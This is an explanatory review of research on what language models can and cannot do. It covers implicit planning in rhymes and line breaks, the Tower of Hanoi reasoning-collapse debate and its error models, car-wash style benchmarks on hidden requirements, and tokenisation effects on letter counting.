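To measure backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. Without the first line, the model has no direct information about the rhyme. If it still tends to supply a word with the intended rhyme, the rest of the second line must have led towards it. All the models supplied such a word more often than chance.

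The researchers found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered a model from "eye" to "heart", it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before writing the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present even in models with a billion parameters.

This conclusion is easier to defend for short phrases than for whole lines. In most of the models, steering at the last word of the first line worked, but steering at the newline token had little effect. Changing the model's representation of "wing" may only change which word the next line has to rhyme with, much as editing the prompt would, so it does not show that the model has already chosen how that line will end.

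In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this distinction by copying internal states from one couplet into another. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the state at the newline, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on it there. When the researchers replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The same replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, so information about a rhyme can be present in a network without being part of a plan.

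*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found clearer planning over short distances. The study gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so choosing between "a" and "an" requires some information about the noun. The smallest models always chose "a", but the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing its features for words like "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an".

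The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. Steering often changed the final rhyme, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models wrote most of the line without much planning, then used the first line's rhyme as they neared the end. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering each model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the words before it. They also found occasional features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night", which could account for some of the effect in Maar's test.

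### Deciding when to break a line

Anthropic's study of line breaks, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), describes in detail how a network can use a word it hasn't yet written. The researchers again used Claude 3.5 Haiku and gave it text with a fixed maximum line width, where the next token is a newline if the next word is too long to fit.

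In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters. The current line has 42 characters and ends with "also called", and the text describes the element with atomic number 13. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and the full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit on the current line.

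Since the model receives tokens rather than letters, it has to add up their lengths, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, work out how much space is left, and compare that with the length of the word it expects. The researchers identified components for each part of this calculation. Some features responded to ranges of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Several attention heads compared the current count with the line width, each most sensitive to a different amount of remaining space. Their combined estimate then interacted with features for "aluminum" to raise the probability of a newline.

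As in the rhyme study, the researchers checked this account by intervening. They replaced the model's representation of the character count with the average representation for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model assigned high probability to newlines in the right places.

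The model looks only one word ahead here, which is much simpler than planning a line of verse. But it leaves little doubt that a later word can affect the next token. When "aluminum" won't fit on the current line, the model outputs a line break because of a word it has not yet written.

### Why one objective gives both results

Next-token training can reward a network for preparing later words. The objective adds up the errors on every token in a text, and later positions can use what the network computed at earlier ones. If information stored at a newline makes "rabbit" easier to predict several tokens later, storing it reduces the total error, even if it doesn't help predict the first word of the line. The rhyme and line-break results are therefore compatible with literally describing the model as a next-token predictor, because the objective specifies only the output, not the internal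 calculation.

This reward disappears when the network has an easier way to predict the later word. On the star graph, it can look up each node from the previous one, so it gains nothing by preparing the rest of the path. Most of the open models treat rhymes similarly, waiting until the end of the line to look back at the word they have to match. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing also reduces the pressure to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" in the training text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on text it has generated itself, as in some forms of post-training.

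Line breaks and the choice between "a" and "an" leave less room for such a shortcut, because the next token depends on a later word. The first node on the star graph also depends on what comes later, but it is much harder to learn. Learning which word is coming is useful to a language model in many other ways, so the model can reuse that prediction to place a newline. On the star graph, a model has to learn a chain of lookups from a single token, which fits Frydenlund's finding that networks succeed when they can learn the chain in parts.

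Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its rhymes alone cannot show that next-token prediction is enough to produce planning. Maar and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested base models. These generally scored lower than the instruction-trained versions, but they too wrote lines that led towards the rhyme and chose articles to suit a noun they had not yet written.

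## Writing out every move of the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed at puzzles that take many simple steps once the puzzles grew large enough, even with room to write tens of thousands of tokens. The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. One would expect reasoning models to cope well with such puzzles, because they can write out their reasoning and don't have to plan a long solution inside one forward pass.

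It has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first peg and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If L(n) is the number of moves, then

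L(n) = 2 × L(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023, and twenty take 1,048,575. The method stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

### The collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles because their difficulty can be raised in small steps and a simulator can check every move. It used the Tower of Hanoi and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

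The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers compared the Claude and DeepSeek models with versions that answer without extended reasoning. The models had to list every move and could not use tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks and almost always failed with eight or more. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks.

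Two further results suggested that a lack of space did not fully explain the failure. The models at first wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini. When the researchers put the recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

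Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledge that puzzles are a narrow sample of reasoning tasks. They do not argue that the models are only token predictors, though the title of their paper could be read that way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the results as further evidence that even the latest reasoning models cannot reason reliably beyond what their training covered.

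### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiments. One objection is that the longer solutions cannot fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000.

This objection is correct for the largest puzzles but does not explain the collapse. Listing every move for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so a model could write the full list many times over. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. When someone else reran the test, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

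Stopping early could explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions a similar interpretation, in which the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish. But stopping early does not explain wrong moves near the start. In response to the criticism, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

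Lawsen was right that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the original experiment counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs. Their main result for this puzzle still holds, because the models mostly failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The Blocks World prompt had a smaller flaw. As Lawsen notes, it asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than one that is merely valid, even though the simulator accepted either. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

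### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than a list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable rates. On this view, the models understood the puzzle, and the original test measured their ability to write out a long list of moves.

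Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

The memorisation point is fair, but it also applies to the original test. If the models already knew the recursive method, the long list of moves mainly tested whether they could carry it out without mistakes, and it would be unsurprising that putting the method in the prompt made no difference.

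To check this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the procedure they supplied for that puzzle has the model try every possible move and go back when it gets stuck, so the model still has to find the solution. The result is therefore weak evidence that models cannot follow exact instructions. Checker Jumping does have a direct strategy, which *LEAD* (2026) includes in its prompts for a later experiment.

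### A small error rate over many moves

A solution counts as correct only if every move is legal and the disks end up in the right place. With moves in place of tokens and p as the accuracy per move, LeCun's formula for compounding errors becomes

P(whole solution correct) = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

At 99.9% accuracy per move, ten disks come out right 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%, of the time.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
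|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. In the 99.9% column, accuracy falls from 88% to 2% as the puzzle grows by five disks. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would show a collapse, even though the model's reliability on each move stayed the same.

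*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) shows how much accuracy per token and accuracy per solution can differ. The study trained small Mamba networks with an external memory on puzzles of up to eight disks. On 12-disk puzzles, the networks got at least 99.75% of tokens right, but the share of puzzles they solved completely varied between training runs.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the errors come from choosing tokens at random. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks at temperature zero, so random choice is not the main cause. A small error rate is still possible, because a network can give a wrong move the highest probability.

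But a constant error rate does not fit the Apple results well. Suppose "nearly perfect" with five disks means 95%. The same accuracy per move would give about 66% with eight disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero. A constant rate would also put the first error at about the same move on average, regardless of the number of disks. Yet Claude got past move 100 with ten disks and sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on larger puzzles.

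Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits poorly on repetitive tasks of this kind. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt: a noise rate, r, and roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one, q. When q is 2, it simplifies to

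accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)).

If c is the number of moves and r is 0.0001 (a value invented for illustration), accuracy is over 99.9% with five disks, 46% with seven and 14% with eight. These figures fit the pattern in the Apple results much more closely than any column of the table does.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, including on some tasks where the prompt supplied the method, but it failed completely in one case. The two researchers offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit does not prove that attention errors are the cause, because other processes could produce a similar curve.

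### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy can also fall during a long task because a model's earlier mistakes become part of its input. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle and then an illegal one. It kept listing invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes 127 moves.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best open model tested, had made a mistake by the 15th turn in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual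 turns also declined as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further when the history contained more errors. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they still did worse when the history contained errors.

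Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest it comes from next-token training. A text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a model that has learned to continue texts should produce one. This argument from token prediction is better than one based on the collapse itself, because it predicts a specific pattern that a general lack of skill would not.

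Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training with rewards for correct answers made these models less likely to continue the text's pattern. The models may also have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also helped models without thinking. All these models output one token at a time, so self-conditioning is not an unavoidable result of generating text that way.

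The study also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Part of this gap may reflect small differences in accuracy per step. If each step has the same accuracy p, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

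Sinha and colleagues therefore regard the Apple results as failures of execution, not of reasoning. The models evidently had a correct plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because they followed it for dozens of moves before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning, so the two groups disagree partly about what "reasoning" means.

### A million moves without an error

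In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes their system, MAKER, which used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning.

MAKER makes a separate request for every move. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The software carries only that move and position forward to the next request, so the model never has a long history of its own moves and mistakes to continue from.

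The system also samples each move repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. In the team's tests, about one short reply in a thousand was wrong, compared with around one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens.

If a single answer is right with probability p, the system needs a lead of k votes, and the task has s steps, then the chance of a perfect solution is

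P(all correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)ˢ.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that all wrong votes go to the same alternative. For 20 disks and 99.9% accuracy per answer, it gives these results.

| Required lead in votes | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Errors were not fully independent. A few positions were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly by reducing these repeated mistakes.

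When each request covered only one move, the error rate stayed about the same however many disks the puzzle had. Individual moves therefore do not get harder for the model as the puzzle grows, and the difficulty comes from writing many of them in one continuous text. A next-token predictor still produced every move, so next-token prediction cannot by itself explain why other models failed at eight disks.

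People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the software kept track of progress, so the result does not show that GPT-4.1 mini can solve hard problems independently. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, the ability to work out how to solve a problem, and they tested only execution. MAKER's result counters the claim that language models cannot reliably follow a long procedure.

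### Newer models

More recent models still fail when the puzzles get large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, at a point that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The study dates from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

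Utsho and colleagues interpret the sharp drops as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect a model that truly reasons to get worse gradually. For the Tower of Hanoi, that inference conflicts with a formula in their paper, which raises the accuracy per step to the power of the number of moves. By that formula, a model that followed the right method but made rare, random slips would also show a sharp drop.

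The best results on Lee's lists of 1,000 room swaps show that the newest models can keep exact track of a puzzle for about as many steps as ten disks require. Lee's prompts listed the swaps, but a model solving the Tower of Hanoi also has to work out each move.

The short puzzles now support the original claim better than the Tower of Hanoi does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, typically by the fourth of 11 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would have solved that puzzle 99% of the time, so the length of the answer cannot explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and that the models had seldom met them in training. This resembles GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers, but River Crossing also requires more search, since the right move is much less obvious than in the Tower of Hanoi. To separate the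 two explanations, researchers would need a puzzle that is just as rare but requires no search.

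## Walking or driving to the car wash

Models fail even at some problems with a one-word answer, though a long answer gives them more chances to make a mistake. In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but many chatbots told them to walk.

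Walking is the usual advice for such a short trip. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, argues that models have learned this advice from a vast number of examples and fail to override it when the errand requires the car. If so, the mistake resembles GPT-4's errors with ciphers, where it produced a probable sentence instead of the correct one. Tang did not check the explanation against training data, but found that the problem extends beyond cars. One question is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Eight models averaged 40% on five questions of this kind, and GPT-4o got none right.

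### Tests from February to July

In the largest early test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose between walking and driving and to give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose driving. Over ten tries, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. GPT-5 chose it seven times out of ten, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2, never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose driving.

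Some of the models' reasons were odd. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking even after mentioning that the car might have to go through the wash. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes recommended driving, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

*The Carwash Test* reports that the blogger chorrocks ran a similar question 20 times on nine systems in March, and about half of them failed. *The Carwash Test, Part II* adds 51 runs from 3 May, of which 21 failed. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with thinking switched off, but all the GPT models except 5.4 passed with it on. This fits the view of Chris Hay, the scientist IBM interviewed, that a model is more likely to get the answer if it can use more tokens.

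More reasoning did not always help. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning but then treated the question as a riddle, and its final answer was to walk. In May, its answer was to drive. The blogger attributes this to an update, but with one run per setting, the change could also be due to chance.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) tested ten models on 16 questions in which someone has to bring an object along. The models were right 73% of the time on average. Wunderlich had also tested four of them.

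| Model | Car-wash question, February | Similar questions, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 of 10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 of 10 | 48% |

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says the original trick no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. That can't explain the higher score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the version in the July test dates from September 2025, before the question spread. The difference must come from the questions or the way the researchers asked them. Wording seems to matter. In Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models chose the car when the options were walking and "take my car", including GPT-5.4, which failed in May both with thinking on and with it off.

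Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be the newest model with a published answer. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, it said to drive and gave the right reason, but this is a single answer, and the question was already famous.

### Four versions of each question

A model can recommend driving without taking the car into account, simply because it tends to recommend driving. One way to test for this is to change the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, since the person can then walk. If the model still recommends driving, its correct answer about washing the car probably came from the same tendency.

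Li and colleagues wrote four versions of each of 100 questions. In one question, the couch is too heavy to carry, but this is not stated in the original version.

| Version | Wording | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement applies | "couch" | Whether the model notices the hidden requirement |
| Requirement removed | "lamp" instead of "couch" | Whether the model changes its answer |
| Requirement stated | Adds that the couch is far too heavy to carry | Whether a reminder helps |
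| Irrelevant detail | Adds that the couch has a light gray cover | Whether any extra clause would help as much |

If p₁ is how often a model picks the cautious option (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p₂ is how often it does so after the edit removes the requirement, its selectivity is

S = p₁ − p₂.

A model that always outputs "drive" gets every question of the first type right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. The table shows four of the ten models and the people who checked the questions.

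| | Cautious option when the requirement applies | Cautious option when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |

All ten models more often applied a requirement that had been removed than missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first, but it came fourth in selectivity. The figure for people somewhat overstates their performance, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which these same people mostly agreed.

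In the first version of this benchmark, no model scored above 75% when all ten of its answers to a question had to be right, and 12 of 14 models did worse when the requirement was removed. The revised paper weakens both findings. The top score of 74.6% covers every type of question in the benchmark, and on questions where the requirement applied, the best models reached 84.5% by the same strict standard. The number of models that did worse is now 11 of 14. The two versions of a question also differed by about ten words on average in the first version of the benchmark, so something other than the requirement could have changed the answers. In the newer set, they differ by at most two words.

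### Knowing the requirement without using it

In August 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman used questions from the older benchmark to argue, in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, that models fail because they don't use the relevant fact rather than because they lack it. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state at the last token of the prompt whether the requirement applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would give 50%. But the classifier's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer (0.13 and 0.22).

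The researchers then copied the model's internal state from the version that states the requirement into the version that doesn't. In Qwen3-14B, this made the right answer about 2,400 times as probable as the tempting one, up from about four times. When they copied the same state into questions without the requirement, the right answer was still more probable, so the copying did not simply make the model more cautious. In GPT-OSS-20B, copying the state had almost no effect.

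Li and colleagues conclude that both models represent the requirement but don't reliably use it in the decision. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Since the older pairs differed in more than the requirement, the classifier may have learned to recognise differences in wording instead. And the state that repaired Qwen3-14B came from a prompt that spelled out the requirement, so the experiment shows that the model can use a stated requirement, but not that it had worked it out unaided.

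The August study also reports that thinking made models apply requirements almost everywhere. With thinking on, four models correctly answered at most 22% of the questions without the requirement. This result probably comes from a grading error. One accuracy in the study's table is below zero, which is impossible. In the revised benchmark paper, Li and colleagues found that an automated judge told about the original requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong once the requirement no longer applied. When they scored the choices directly, a prompt to think step by step barely changed the selectivity of any of the four models they tried.

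### When shorter answers are better

If the GPT models solve the car-wash question only with thinking on, switching it off hides an ability they have. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, April 2026) reported the opposite effect, with a length limit raising the scores of large models.

Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then tested three small and four larger models on these 115 problems, using three prompts. The brief prompt allowed up to 50 words for mathematics, ten words for reading questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice.

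| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Typical length for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 84.4% | 40.2% | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 57 tokens |

Hakim argues that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much, possibly because post-training rewarded thorough answers. These models did best with brief reasoning, rather than none or an unlimited amount.

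The effect is real in these results but probably smaller than it looks. Hakim selected problems on which large models had done badly with one particular prompt, so almost any other prompt would probably raise their scores. The brief multiple-choice prompt also asked for a letter, which the ordinary one did not, and the scoring program counted a reply as wrong if it could not find a clear choice. Hakim checked a random sample of 200 replies and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but the sample may have included few of the affected problems.

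The reversal in the title, in which large models overtook small ones, also occurred on only two of the five tests, which together contributed 24 problems. Small models still led overall with the brief prompt. A gain of 26 points on 7.7% of problems would add about two points to a model's total score, and Hakim did not test whether brevity lowers scores on the other 92%. Most of the models are from 2023 and 2024. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound because the larger models chosen for the experiment were especially prone to the problem.

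Even a modest effect matters when interpreting a failure under a constrained prompt. The same kind of limit can lower a score on one task and raise it on another, so neither the restricted nor the unrestricted score is automatically the better measure of competence. Tang found a similar pattern with extended thinking, which raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each but lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions by 27 points.

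### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept that models have the relevant facts and still count the failure as evidence against the models. If a system works by shallow association, "car wash" will call up facts about cars and "50 metres" will call up walking, but nothing will give one priority over the other. We should then expect the system to sometimes fail to use facts it has.

The best support for this comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured the preference of seven open models as

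s(d) = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive),

where d is the distance and a positive score favours walking. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where the answer should depend on distance. If a model treated the car as essential, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance and the line would be flat. Instead, the car-wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee-shop scores did, only from a lower starting point.

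| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, first prefers driving | Car wash, first prefers driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

A score of +4.9 means that walking is about 134 times as probable as driving. Of the seven models, only GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at ordinary car-wash distances, because its initial preference for walking was small. The errand shifted every model's preference but did not determine the answer, which is how a system that adds up associations would behave.

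But the researchers read these scores immediately after the prompt, before the model could write anything, so the experiment shows only models' immediate answers. It also included none of the models that did best on the paired questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly switched its usual answer in 88 of the 100 pairs, often because of a single changed word. A fixed association between short distances and walking is hard to reconcile with that result. People also fail to use facts they know. More than a quarter of Wunderlich's 10,000 participants chose to walk, though presumably nearly all of them knew that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

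Repeating the distance experiment with new objects and errands that are not famous, and letting models reason in writing before they answer, would help settle this. If the answer still shifts with distance when the errand requires the car, that would support the sceptic's account. If changing one word of the errand reliably reverses the answer at every short distance, association with distance is not enough to explain the answer.

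A second test would examine the models' internal states, using the newer pairs of questions that differ by only a word or two. Researchers could copy the internal state from a question with an unstated requirement into its partner, which has no such requirement. If the answer changed to the cautious one, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect, this would be evidence that the model inferred the requirement and used it to decide. Researchers would also need to show that the copied state carries the requirement and not just a finished answer, for example by checking that it has the right effect in questions with a different pair of options.

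## Tracing a limit to its cause

Copying an internal state from one car-wash question into another is an example of a general method in which a researcher changes one part of the system, holds the rest fixed, and sees whether the failure goes away. Without this step, a researcher can easily blame "the model" for a mistake that came from the tokeniser, or from software that deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

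### Changing one part at a time

Boman divides a running language model into seven "tapes", a term from the theory of computation for separate stores of information. The tapes include the prompt, the token history, the network's weights and the scores for the next token. The number matters little, since a researcher could merge some stores or split others. The division is useful because it shows where a researcher can intervene.

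| Part of the system | What a researcher can change | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Split the same text into different tokens | Whether the division into tokens affects the answer |
| Learned computation | Replace or remove an internal state at a chosen layer and token | Whether the network uses that state to answer |
| Choice of token | Keep the probabilities but change the rule for picking a token | Whether the error lies in the probabilities or in the pick |
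| Text fed back to the model | Insert, remove or corrupt written steps before the answer | Whether later forward passes use those steps |

Several experiments on the earlier puzzles were interventions of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at the Tower of Hanoi at temperature zero, so random choice of tokens was not the main cause. GPT-4 decoded ciphers less accurately when it wrote asterisks in place of letters, so it must have been using the letters it wrote.

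Boman calls a system sensitive at stage j if a specified change there alters its average error:

Δⱼ = average error without the change − average error with the change, where Δⱼ ≠ 0.

A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. Both averages cover the same kind of question, and if the software picks tokens at random, they must also cover repeated runs. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in 40 of 100 words, but only 10 when the prompt spells the words out. The difference in error rates is then Δ = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

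A positive Δ means that the change helps. It does not prove that the error had a single cause at that stage, because a change early in the process alters everything after it. Two changes can also fix the same error. If written reasoning fixed 35 of the 40 words and spelling them out fixed 30, at least 25 words could be fixed by either change alone, assuming that neither caused new errors. For those words, it would be a mistake to name either the tokeniser or the lack of written reasoning as the only cause.

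### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", often answering two. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model receives tokens, not letters. Most tokenisers build tokens from character sequences that are frequent in text, and different tokenisers split "strawberry" differently.

| Possible split | r's in each token | Total |
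|---|---|---|
| str + aw + berry | 1 + 0 + 2 | 3 |
| st + raw + berry | 0 + 1 + 2 | 3 |
| strawberry | 3 | 3 |

The total is the same in every row, and Boman proves that this holds for any letter and any split, as long as the tokens join up to form the word. A network could therefore store a table of how many times each letter occurs in each token and add up the counts. For 26 letters and 256,000 tokens, about the largest vocabulary among small open models in 2024, the table would have about 6.7 million entries, far fewer than the billions of parameters in such a model. Tokenisation makes the letters harder to access, but it doesn't remove the information.

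To answer correctly, the network must have learned how its tokens are spelled and how to count. There is good evidence that models learn the spelling. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested on ciphers passed a spelling test. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) examined how models with about seven billion parameters turn a single token into its letters, with prompts such as "hello : h e l l o". It used single tokens because a word split into "token" and "s" would give away its last letter. Models with about three billion parameters were tried first but could not spell accurately enough for the study. Networks evidently have to learn spelling in training, and small networks learn less of it.

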